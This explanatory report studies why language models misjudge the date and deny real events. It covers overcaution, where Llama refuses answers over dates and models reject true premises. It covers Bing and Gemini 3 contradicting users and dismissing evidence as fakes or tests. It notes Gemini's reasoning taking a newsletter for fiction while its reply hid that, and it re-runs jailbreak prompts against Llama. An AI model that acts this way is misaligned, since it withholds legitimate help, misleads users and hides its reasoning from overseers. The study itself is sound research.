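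OLMo 2 learned to state 2023 as the current year, which was the last year of its pre-training data and the most common year in its post-training examples. It didn't allow for the time between training and deployment. A developer could compensate by shifting the years in the examples forward, but shifting every year would also change the dates of historical events such as the Moon landing.

### Telling a model the year

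The usual remedy is to put the year in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B trained without such prompts stated the right year 50.7% of the time. A second version, trained with the prompt "The current year is 2023", did so 94.6% of the time, even though its training included no other year in that position. This improvement is consistent with Gao and colleagues' suggestion, in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, that instructions to assume an earlier cutoff may fail because post-training never includes them.

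The tense-based year matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time. The table compares the prompted model with the models trained on shifted years:

| Target year | Stated year, with prompt | Year from tense, with prompt | Year from tense, after training on shifted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 | 2040 |
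| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 | 2022 |

The 1.7% is 6 of the 351 years, most of which nobody would put in a real prompt. The prompted model's tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could not have matched more than 12 of them, or 3.4%. For a model with data to 2023, the years that matter are the next few. The only target in the table close to that range is 2029, and the tense matched it. So the result shows that a prompt can't move the implied year very far, but it doesn't show that a model told that the year is 2025 would write about 2024 in the wrong tense.

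Editing the model's parameters could move either the stated year or the implied year toward a target, but not both at once. One edit set the stated year exactly for all eight targets but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. Another brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the computation. Tense depends on the tokens that make up the year, whereas the researchers found no consistent location for the stated year across different wordings of the question.

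Larger and newer models gave mixed results when the researchers put the year in the system prompt:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Year from tense matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
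| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B version on both measures, so size alone does not solve the problem. But Qwen3.5 27B adjusted its tense correctly for more than half of the 351 years, which a model with a fixed implied year could not do. Exact match is also a strict test, because a miss of one year counts the same as a miss of a century.

These results could matter in practice if a model gave the year as 2026 but described the events of 2025 as still to come. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured one word after a fixed opening, but an ordinary conversation has much more context to determine the tense. They did not test whether a model with a mismatched implied year makes more mistakes when it calculates someone's age, chooses search terms or decides whether an event has happened. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters,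 so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

### Dates that nobody chose

Some prompts, such as GPT-5's hidden system prompt, contain a date that neither the user nor the developer put there. Willison (2025) found in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that a developer's own system prompt does not replace the hidden one. When Willison added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, GPT-5 still gave the correct date, in French. A developer who tells the model to assume a different date would therefore leave it with two conflicting dates.

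Many downloadable models get the date from their chat template, which reads the computer's clock. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested whether this date affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with dates. They used six models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and 96 questions from each of four tests, covering general knowledge, maths, following instructions and programming. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a rerun with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, and any difference between two runs came from the date.

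Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, while the score moved by only 2.3 percentage points. If a answers go from right to wrong and b go the other way, out of n questions, then

$$\text{share switched} = \frac{a+b}{n}, \qquad \text{change in score} = \frac{|a-b|}{n}$$

and the score hardly changes when a and b are similar. SmolLM3, for example, switched about a fifth of its answers on the programming test, while its score moved by 3.5 points.

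Most of the date's effect on answers probably comes from a general sensitivity to small changes. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the answers, and changing the number of prompts the computer processed at once switched 4.2%. Zahran and colleagues do not claim that models are especially sensitive to dates. But the date changes every day, even when nobody changes the setup. None of the 11 evaluation packages they examined fixes the date by default, and none of 16 published papers that used models whose templates insert the date stated which date was used.

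The two Llama models responded to the date itself. Moving the date by one day changed about half as many of their answers as swapping one random date for another. For Llama 3.2 3B, dates in January changed the output five times as much as a typical date did. But no date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models.

Refusals follow a similar pattern. On 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed how often a model refused. Dates in 1941 and 1963 raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 6% to around 20%. The rate for Mistral's 24B model also rose, from 12% to 24%.

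Realistic dates had a larger effect on prompts that had already got past a model's safeguards. The researchers took 786 prompts that had succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B with the date 26 April 2026, and ran them again with other dates from 2024 to 2026. Depending on the date, 68% to 85% still worked, and only 2.5% failed on all eight random dates. Prompts chosen because they succeeded once are likely to include many borderline cases, so some would fail after almost any change.

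### Why only Llama loses accuracy

To find the worst case, Zahran and colleagues searched some 3.7 million possible date strings for the ones that changed each model's output most. The largest losses were all in Llama models:

| Model | Test | Date in the prompt | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 |
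| Llama 3.2 3B | Following instructions | 28 September 1963 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | General knowledge | 25 February 1941 | 18.8 |

The other four models had no statistically significant losses. The Llama models mostly lost points by refusing to answer, sometimes giving the date as the reason. One reply included the words "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". Llama 3.2 3B still had most of the knowledge. With the 1941 date, its score fell by 18.8 points when the researchers read its replies, but by only 5.2 points when they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

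Llama's template prints the December 2023 cutoff directly above the date, so a date in 1941 contradicts it. The researchers changed that line for Llama 3.2 3B to see whether the contradiction was responsible:

| Cutoff in the template | Loss on general knowledge, dated 1941 | Loss on following instructions, dated 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
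| Line deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |

Most of the loss disappears when the cutoff is moved to 1900, which removes the contradiction. But the loss also shrinks when the cutoff is moved to 3000, which keeps the contradiction, so the order of the two dates explains only part of the effect. Nor does it explain the loss with the year 3846, which comes after the cutoff. The exact date also matters. With the day fixed at 14 July, Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 5.2 points on either the general knowledge or the maths test, whatever the year, including 3846 and 1342.

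The other four templates also print a cutoff, but their models answered normally. The difference probably comes from how Meta trained Llama to respond to dates and cutoffs, but the study did not examine training examples. An accidental wrong date is less worrying than these results suggest, because 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a misconfigured clock can produce, changed scores by about 6 points at most, in either direction.

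### Estimating the date without a clock

If its prompt contains no date, a model can still do better than repeating the last year in its training data. The estimate has three parts:

$$\text{today} \approx \text{apparent cutoff} + \text{coverage correction} + \text{deployment gap}$$

The apparent cutoff is the last period from which the model can recall many events in detail. Some models in *LLMLagBench* had more than one drop in accuracy, and for those the last drop is the better starting point.

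The coverage correction accounts for the training data's thin coverage of the final months before the cutoff. The news-based test suggests a correction of about three months and the illustrative curve for delayed coverage suggests about eight, so six is a reasonable middle value. If the prompt gives the cutoff, the model can start from that date and skip the correction.

The deployment gap averages about 11 months under the assumptions used for Claude Fable 5. It can be as short as 5 months just after release, and it reached about 29 months for Claude Opus 3 before Anthropic retired the model.

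OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b makes a useful example because its dates are known. Its last drop in accuracy on the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard was in September 2023.

| Step | Early estimate | Best guess | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent cutoff | September 2023 | September 2023 | September 2023 |
| Add the coverage correction (3, 6 or 8 months) | December 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 |
| Add the deployment gap (5, 11 or 29 months) | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2026 |

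A good answer would be that it is probably 2025, but could be any time from mid-2024 to late 2026. Zahran and colleagues dated their main prompts for this model 17 June 2026, which is inside the range but 16 months after the best guess. The coverage correction explains 3 of those months, because the published cutoff is June 2024. The other 13 come from the deployment gap, which was 24 months instead of 11. OpenAI released the model 14 months after its cutoff, and people were still using it the following year.

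The best guess is still much closer to the actual date than the alternatives. A model that treated its apparent cutoff as the present would be 33 months behind, and one that relied on the September 2021 cutoff gpt-oss-20b reports would be almost five years behind.

The gap between a model's cutoff and the date it is used may generally be longer for models that people can download, since no developer can retire every copy. In Zahran and colleagues' study, the main prompts included dates from 12 to about 32 months after the cutoffs in the six models' templates. This is a small sample chosen by one research group, but it suggests that a downloadable model should guess a later date and allow a wider range.

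### When the conversation contains a date

A date in the conversation should normally replace the model's own estimate. gpt-oss-20b has no reason to guess 2025 when its prompt gives the date as 17 June 2026. Less direct evidence also helps. If a user pastes a report of an event from March 2026, the current date must be March 2026 or later, unless the report is fictional or wrong. But a model may fail to update even on good evidence, as Gemini 3 did when it denied that it was 2025.

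An application can also stop supplying the date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that Gemini 2.5 had given the correct date a few days earlier but now kept giving the year as 2024. One suspected that Google's AI Studio had stopped passing it the date. That would fit the Stanford results, in which the year a model states without a prompt comes from its training, but nobody in the thread could check what the model was receiving.

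The date supplied to a model is sometimes out of date. Llama 3.1's template inserts 26 July 2024 as today's date unless the developer provides another. Zahran and colleagues found the same default date in a public leaderboard's logs of a test of Llama 3.2 3B run two months later. If a reliable document in the conversation has a later date than the one in the prompt, the later date is the better guide.

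The simplest solution is to let the model look up the date, if the software allows it. In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents*, a thread about the coding tool Cursor writing wrong dates into files, one reply recommended telling the model to get the date from the computer's terminal.

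## Why models deny events they never learned of

A model that takes the year to be 2024 will treat an event from 2025 as something that has not happened yet. This may be why ChatGPT 5.2 told Earp that María Corina Machado had never received the Nobel Peace Prize. But if someone asks why Machado won, a model that knows nothing of the award could respond in four ways, and denial is only one of them:

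| Response | What the model might reply | What usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No information | It has no record of the award, which may be too recent for its training data | Post-training that teaches the model to decline, or a rule in the software |
| Invention | An explanation with a made-up quotation from the Nobel committee | Training to produce plausible text and to give an answer |
| Outdated answer given as current | The latest winner is Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won in 2024 | Older text in the training data, and no allowance for the deployment gap |
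| Denial | Machado has never won the prize | The missing fact, plus an assumption that the model would know if she had |

Models that report having no information have usually learned to do so in post-training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused nearly all of the *LLMLagBench* questions about events after its measured cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a model that disclaimed knowledge of everything from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff. A developer can also add a rule for a single event. After a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta programmed its chatbot to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. Kaplan (2024) wrote for the company in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the chatbot still gave wrong answers in a small number of cases, and sometimes asserted that the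 shooting hadn't happened.

Models' tendency to invent answers comes more directly from pre-training, because text that follows a question usually contains an answer. In the forum thread *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that the model had offered to add references about a war to a website, but every link led to an error page. Models also tend to accept what a question assumes. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that a GPT model rejected 84% of false assumptions, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. A model that rarely challenges a question will accept a real event absent from its training data as readily as an invented one, so its agreement is not evidence that it learned of the event.

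An outdated answer can be hard to notice because it was once correct. In another thread, *Massive miss in calculating Social Security benefits*, a user reported that Gemini had reduced an estimated US pension under the Windfall Elimination Provision, a rule repealed in January 2025, even though the system date was in 2026. The same outdated information can lead a model to deny an event. If a user says that the rule no longer exists, the model must either revise its answer or contradict the user.

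### Taking the last known state for the present

The best-known early case is from February 2023, a week after Microsoft announced a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. A user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and Bing replied that the film, in cinemas since December, was not out yet. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, quotes Bing as giving the date as 12 February 2023 and saying this was before the film's release date, 16 December 2022.

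Bing therefore had the right date but still said the film's release was in the future. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing said the year was 2022 instead. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus, and later demanded an apology. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) reproduces much of the conversation and judges the screenshots genuine because they match other users' reports. Microsoft told *Fortune* that it expected mistakes during the preview.

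A prompt that users extracted from Bing dated the model's internal knowledge to "some point in the year of 2021" and told it to update that knowledge with web searches. Text from 2021 could only have described the film as forthcoming. A search might not have helped, because older web pages would have described it the same way. It's hard to say more about the cause because nobody outside Microsoft could see what the search returned.

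Later models have made the same mistake in less dramatic ways. In April 2025, a user found that Gemini 2.5 had called dates in 2025 "far in the future" in its reasoning and blamed the clock on the user's machine. According to the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model apologised as soon as the user asked what day it was. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user showed a model a picture of a log with a 2026 date, and the model took the date for a bug. Somebody who trusted that answer could waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The fix suggested in the thread was to state the date in the prompt.

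These cases fit the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that a small model states a current year it learned from its training examples. Their experiments did not test whether stating a wrong year leads a model to deny events. The evidence for that link comes from conversations like these, which people shared because they were strange.

### Gemini 3 in November 2025

The most detailed example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, he told the model the date. It denied that the year was 2025. By Karpathy's account, it kept generating reasons why this must be a trick or an elaborate joke.

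Karpathy then gave Gemini 3 articles, images and Google Image Search results. It replied that they were AI-generated fakes, citing small details in the thumbnails as proof, and that real Wikipedia entries were forgeries. Karpathy eventually noticed that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini 3 looked up the news and reversed its position. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, it confirmed the headlines it had dismissed, including one about a delay to the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, described "a massive case of temporal shock" and apologised for gaslighting Karpathy.

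The report attributes the episode to Gemini 3's pre-training data ending in 2024. Karpathy adds that this may have been an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model had some evidence against the new one.

A model can deny recent events even when its prompt gives the correct date. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue and read the summary of its reasoning that Google displays. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. According to the summary, Gemini 3 treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction, including its mention of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. Its reply offered ordinary editing suggestions and gave no sign that it had taken the text for fiction.

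The habit was still there three months later. On 12 February 2026, jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published reasoning from Gemini 3 Pro, this time with search switched on and working:

| Question | How the reasoning explained the search results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Alternate reality or satire, because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term |
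| Which language models are at the frontier? | Speculation about fictional future models such as GPT-5.2 |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | Simulated results, probably part of a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | A wrong system clock, a request for predictions or a "testing mode" |

In the *Charlie Kirk Show* case, the prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning cited it as further evidence of a test. Adding the date to a prompt will not correct a model that treats the date as part of a made-up scenario.

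These are individual observations, and people are more likely to post odd reasoning than dull reasoning. The answers were also much better than the reasoning. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the Department of War, and jefftk writes that it "does nearly always get to a reasonable answer". Much of the harm was wasted time and tokens. A test that checked only final answers would have missed the faulty reasoning.

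In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* listed doubt about the date among the known traits of Gemini 3 Flash, and traced it partly to answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to 3 Pro. Other models may have the same problem. In a quick test of two of Google's smaller Gemma models and one Qwen model, a reader who commented on the post found that the Gemma models doubted the date only slightly more often than the Qwen model. This evidence does not cover Gemini 4.

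### What a question reveals about an event

A model without any record of an event can still estimate whether it happened, because people ask about real events far more often than about imaginary ones. Suppose that an event E had a 1% chance of happening during the period the model hasn't seen, and that people are 100 times as likely to ask about it if it is real. Call the question Q. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the event happened:

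$$\frac{P(E \mid Q)}{P(\text{not } E \mid Q)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(Q \mid E)}{P(Q \mid \text{not } E)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 100 \approx 1.01$$

Being asked about a very unlikely event is enough to raise its probability to about 50% (odds of 1.01 to 1).

The 1% depends on how much time the model allows for. If the event is equally likely in every month and has a 1% chance over 11 months, the estimate for Claude Fable 5's average deployment gap, then the results for other gaps are:

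| Time the model assumes has passed | Chance of the event before the question | Chance after the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1 month | 0.09% | 8% |
| 5 months | 0.5% | 31% |
| 11 months | 1% | 50% |
| 29 months | 2.6% | 73% |

If no time has passed since the end of the training data, nothing can have happened since then. On that assumption, the prior probability of any later event is zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays zero whatever the evidence. A wrong assumption about the date therefore leads to a wrong answer about every event since the training data ended.

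Further evidence makes the difference larger. Suppose the user pastes a news article that would be 50 times as likely to exist if the event were real. For a model that allowed for 11 months, the odds rise to about 50 to 1, or 98%. A model that started at zero can only explain the article as a forgery, a joke, satire or a test, as Gemini 3 did. Each new piece of evidence required a more elaborate explanation, so showing the model more articles made the argument worse.

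A language model doesn't work through this formula when it answers, and Gemini 3 can't have started from a probability of exactly zero, since it changed its answer after running its own searches. The multiplier of 100 is only an illustration, and it would be much lower for a celebrity who is the subject of frequent death hoaxes. A pasted article is also weaker evidence if the person who invented the event could have invented the article.

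### Reading silence as evidence

Sometimes a model is right to conclude that an event didn't happen because it has no record of it. If a user asks why Angela Merkel won the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize, a model should answer that she did not. Any model trained on the web would have met thousands of mentions of such an award. The value of silence depends on c, the chance that the model would know about the event if it had happened:

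$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 100 \times (1 - c)$$

For a famous event from long before the cutoff, c might be 99%, which brings the probability back down from 50% to 1%. For an event in the thinly covered last months of the training data, c might be 50%, which brings it down to 34%. After the cutoff, c is zero, so silence is not evidence and the probability stays at 50%. A model that treats an October 2025 prize like a 2015 prize is applying an inference that is sound only for the period its training data covers.

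Post-training could strengthen the habit of denying unfamiliar events. Developers write or collect most of the examples while the model's knowledge is still fairly fresh, so if an example contains a claim the model has no record of, somebody probably made it up as a test. A model that learned to reject such claims would be right nearly every time in training but wrong more and more often after release. This is conjecture, but it would explain why models deny well-documented events so confidently.

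Models seem to make the same inference in related tasks. In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user asked Gemini 2.5 what it had concluded about the time. It answered that the date was 20 June 2024, partly because it couldn't open web addresses containing later dates. A page can fail to open for many reasons, but the model chose the explanation that fit its estimate.

*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a system that could search for evidence about a video's claims. When a video claimed that an asteroid had hit the moon, the search part found no credible reports and correctly called the video fake. In other cases, it treated missing evidence as proof that something had not happened. A second part, which judged videos by their content alone, was too sceptical of unusual but real events. The system labelled one real video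 fake partly because the model concluded that 29 February 2024 did not exist.

A model may also call a claim false because it cannot verify it. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models real news articles and no way to look anything up. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called entertainment news fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. In a sample of the errors, one recurring pattern was rejecting claims about people's private lives as impossible to verify. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was an entertainment fact-checker roughly halved its errors, but the same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2.

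The articles in Lai's study did not cover events after the models' cutoffs. A direct test would be to ask a model about real and invented events from before and after its cutoff, and check whether it denies those after the cutoff as confidently as those before it.

### Training models to reject false premises

Developers have good reason to want models that challenge false claims in questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for catching false premises, from changing the system prompt to further training. In almost every setting, however, the methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones.

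To find out why, they took the premises out of the questions and asked models to judge them one at a time. Some premises were simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, and others were about cancer:

| Model and source of information | Subject | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, memory only | Wikidata facts | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Wikidata facts | 94% | 76% |
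| Gemini 3 Flash, memory only | Cancer | 93% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, memory only, with reasoning | Cancer | 98% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, memory only | Wikidata facts | 96% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, memory only | Wikidata facts | 98% | 9% |

The high scores on false premises are less impressive given the last column. Gemma 4 E4B rejected nearly every premise, true or false. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject premises they cannot verify. On the cancer questions, letting Gemini 3 Flash reason first made it reject even more true premises.

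Most real questions have true premises. When Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, about 13% contained a false one. If 13% of premises are false and a model checks them as Gemini 3 Flash checked the Wikidata facts from memory, the share of its rejections that are mistaken is

$$\frac{0.87 \times 0.26}{0.87 \times 0.26 + 0.13 \times 0.92} \approx 65\%$$

About two in three corrections would be wrong, and more than four in five on the cancer premises. When Wang and colleagues weighted both kinds of question by their real frequency, asking the model the question without any special check gave the best overall results.

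These experiments show that pushing a model to look for false premises also makes it reject true ones it can't confirm. A model can't confirm any event after its cutoff, so it may reject true premises about recent events for the same reason. However, the experiments did not focus on recent news. They used a separate checking step, and most changed the prompt rather than the training.

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page or document to take control of a model. A model that learned to distrust surprising text might also distrust surprising news, though this connection is a guess. Gemini 3's behaviour with Karpathy is consistent with it, since the model rejected headlines he pasted but accepted them once its own search tool returned them. The examples from jefftk count against it, since results from the search tool were doubted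 there too.

### An experiment on the cause

In one study, Google DeepMind researchers investigated where Gemini's doubt about the date comes from by changing the training and measuring the effect. They wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and had another model check how often Gemini expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

They took the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained and gave it supervised fine-tuning, the post-training step that uses example answers. They used the same 10,000 prompts each time, from the training set for Ai2's Olmo 3, and varied who had written the answers:

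| Example answers | Did the trained model doubt the date? |
|---|---|
| All from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| All from the Olmo data (written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) | No |
| Gemini for the 734 prompts with a date in an answer, Olmo for the rest | Yes |
| Olmo for those 734 prompts, Gemini for the rest | No |
| Those 734 prompts removed, Gemini for the rest | Yes, almost as much as before |

The pre-trained model was the same in every row and lacked knowledge of 2026, so a knowledge gap alone is not enough to make a model doubt the date. The example answers determined whether it did, and as few as 7% of them could be enough to make the difference.

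The last row is surprising because removing the 734 prompts barely changed the doubt, whereas replacing their answers with Olmo's removed it. Google DeepMind's researchers think that the remaining Gemini answers are consistent with an assistant that doubts dates, so a model trained on them infers that trait unless some examples show otherwise. They couldn't identify which features of the answers convey the trait. When they mixed answers from the two sources at random, the doubt rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which also suggests that many examples contribute to it.

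In November 2025, Alice Blair suspected that Gemini 3 had come to expect a test everywhere because Google had put it through too much reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, on artificial tests. But the trait appears in models that have had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, found that such models also behave much like the released versions of Gemini on various other safety tests. Blair's theory could still be right about where the habit began, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the example answers, had been through reinforcement learning itself.

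The experiment measured doubt about the date, which is only part of denial. A model might accept that it is 2026 and still insist that Machado never won a prize. The experiment also does not show whether the examples teach the model a wrong year, a habit of treating missing information as evidence that an event did not happen, or a general distrust of what users provide. It does show that a developer can remove the doubt without collecting newer data, by using example answers that handle recent dates sensibly.

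### When doubt is justified

A model that believed every user would repeat false claims, because people give models false information by mistake, as a joke or to get an article about something that never happened. Many of the real events that models deny also sound unlikely, such as the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. False reports are most common when news is fresh. Kaplan notes that confusion and conspiracy theories surrounded the Trump shooting, including many claims that it never took place.

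A model can often judge a claim about an unfamiliar event by its content. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used false claims about eight events that a model reported having no reliable knowledge of. The model gave a verdict on each claim and the basis for that verdict. It cited general knowledge for 122 of the 240 false claims in the final set. For example, it could judge a claim about an unfamiliar World Economic Forum meeting because the organisation does not implant microchips in people. It matched another 9 claims to familiar conspiracy theories. For 108 claims, or 45%, it reported no reliable basis for a judgement.

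Those figures come from the model's own account of what it knows, which can be wrong, but the division is still useful. A claim about microchips contradicts things that don't change from year to year, so the model can reject it however long ago its training ended. A claim that somebody won a prize, resigned or died contradicts only an earlier situation, and such situations change all the time.

A good reply to Earp would therefore have begun by saying that the model had no record of Machado winning the Nobel Peace Prize, but that the award might be too recent for its training data. The model could have added that it knew she shared the 2024 Sakharov Prize, in case Earp had confused the two. Then it could have explained which parts of Machado's career would be the likely grounds for a Nobel if she had won. After Earp pasted the sentence from the *New York Times*, the model should have treated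 the award as probably real. Instead, it called the sentence "factually wrong" without the knowledge to support that claim.

A conditional answer does little harm if the event turns out to be invented, because the model has not stated that the event happened. The risk is greater when a user wants the model to act on the news, such as by sending money or publishing an obituary. A model with no record of the event should then ask for confirmation first and explain that its information may be out of date.

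## When web search helps and when it fails

A chatbot with web search can answer questions about events missing from its training data. To do so, it has to recognise that a question calls for newer information, write a query that finds it, and pick out the right facts from the results. If those facts contradict its training data, it also has to choose which to use. Each step can fail, and a skipped search is especially hard to notice because an answer from memory can look just like one based on current news.

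### The Maduro test

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured him. WIRED used the free, default versions because most people use those, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the magazine at length.

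ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. It suggested that sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or reports of sanctions and criminal charges had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise, saying that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom WIRED had asked for an explanation, says in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

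WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had training data only up to September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Tow Center tried the same prompt on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web this time and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the wrong answers came from ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

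Searching the web is slow and uses a lot of computing resources, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Automated systems decide when to search based on signals in the prompt and the conversation, and companies do not disclose how these systems work. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question. The Tow Center argues that if ChatGPT then fails to search on a straightforward question about the news, that is a product defect. Treating the failure as expected behaviour leaves users to anticipate it when they can't see its causes.

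Marcus gives an explanation closer to WIRED's, that language models are "stuck in the past" and companies keep patching individual errors. But Marcus also found that ChatGPT reported the news correctly a couple of hours later, and a Slashdot commenter got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT needed to search, but not why its answer changed within hours.

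But the Tow Center's retest doesn't prove that ChatGPT skipped the search on the first morning. By 5 January far more pages covered the raid, and OpenAI may have changed something in between, as Marcus suspects. ChatGPT could also have searched on 3 January and found only older pages. Asking the question many times within the same hour, and recording whether a search ran each time, would have settled this.

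Perplexity seems less likely to have skipped the search. Few if any models in use at the time had training data from late 2025, so that date probably came from pages Perplexity had retrieved or from its prompt. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that Perplexity devoted less computation to the question and so may have relied on stale data.

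### Questions that do not look like news

Earp asked ChatGPT why Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize. Nothing in the question showed that it was about a recent event. It contained no date or word such as "latest", and it could just as well have been about a prize from 1995. ChatGPT apparently answered from memory.

Earp remembered seeing the headlines about the prize, but began to doubt that memory after ChatGPT called the *New York Times* wrong as well, and checked Google. The Tow Center warns that confident denials like these can persuade users that somebody has misled them.

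Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured how much the wording of a question matters. They used 200 multiple-choice questions about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 200 about widely known facts. Every question included the option "not enough information". They tested five commercial models with their developers' own search tools, but could not reliably tell when the Claude and Gemini models had searched. The other three gave these results:

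| Model | Searched on widely known facts | Searched on news questions with a time cue | Searched on news questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast failed to search a total of 37 times on the news questions. In 34 of those cases, the question had no time cue (a year or a word such as "recent" or "current"). Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not compare the same question with and without a cue, so the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. But the pattern fits what happened to Earp.

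Most of the 37 missed searches did no harm. The models chose the right answer 22 times, "not enough information" 11 times and a wrong answer 4 times. Choosing the right answer is easier in multiple choice than on an open question like Earp's, because a model can rule out unlikely options.

Mistral Small failed in a different way. It did not search on 152 of the 191 news questions with usable results, and on 90 of those 152 it chose "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. So a model can report that it lacks a fact and still not look it up. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the model to search only for current information or obscure facts it did not know. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of an error in the test software, so the comparison between the models isn't quite fair.

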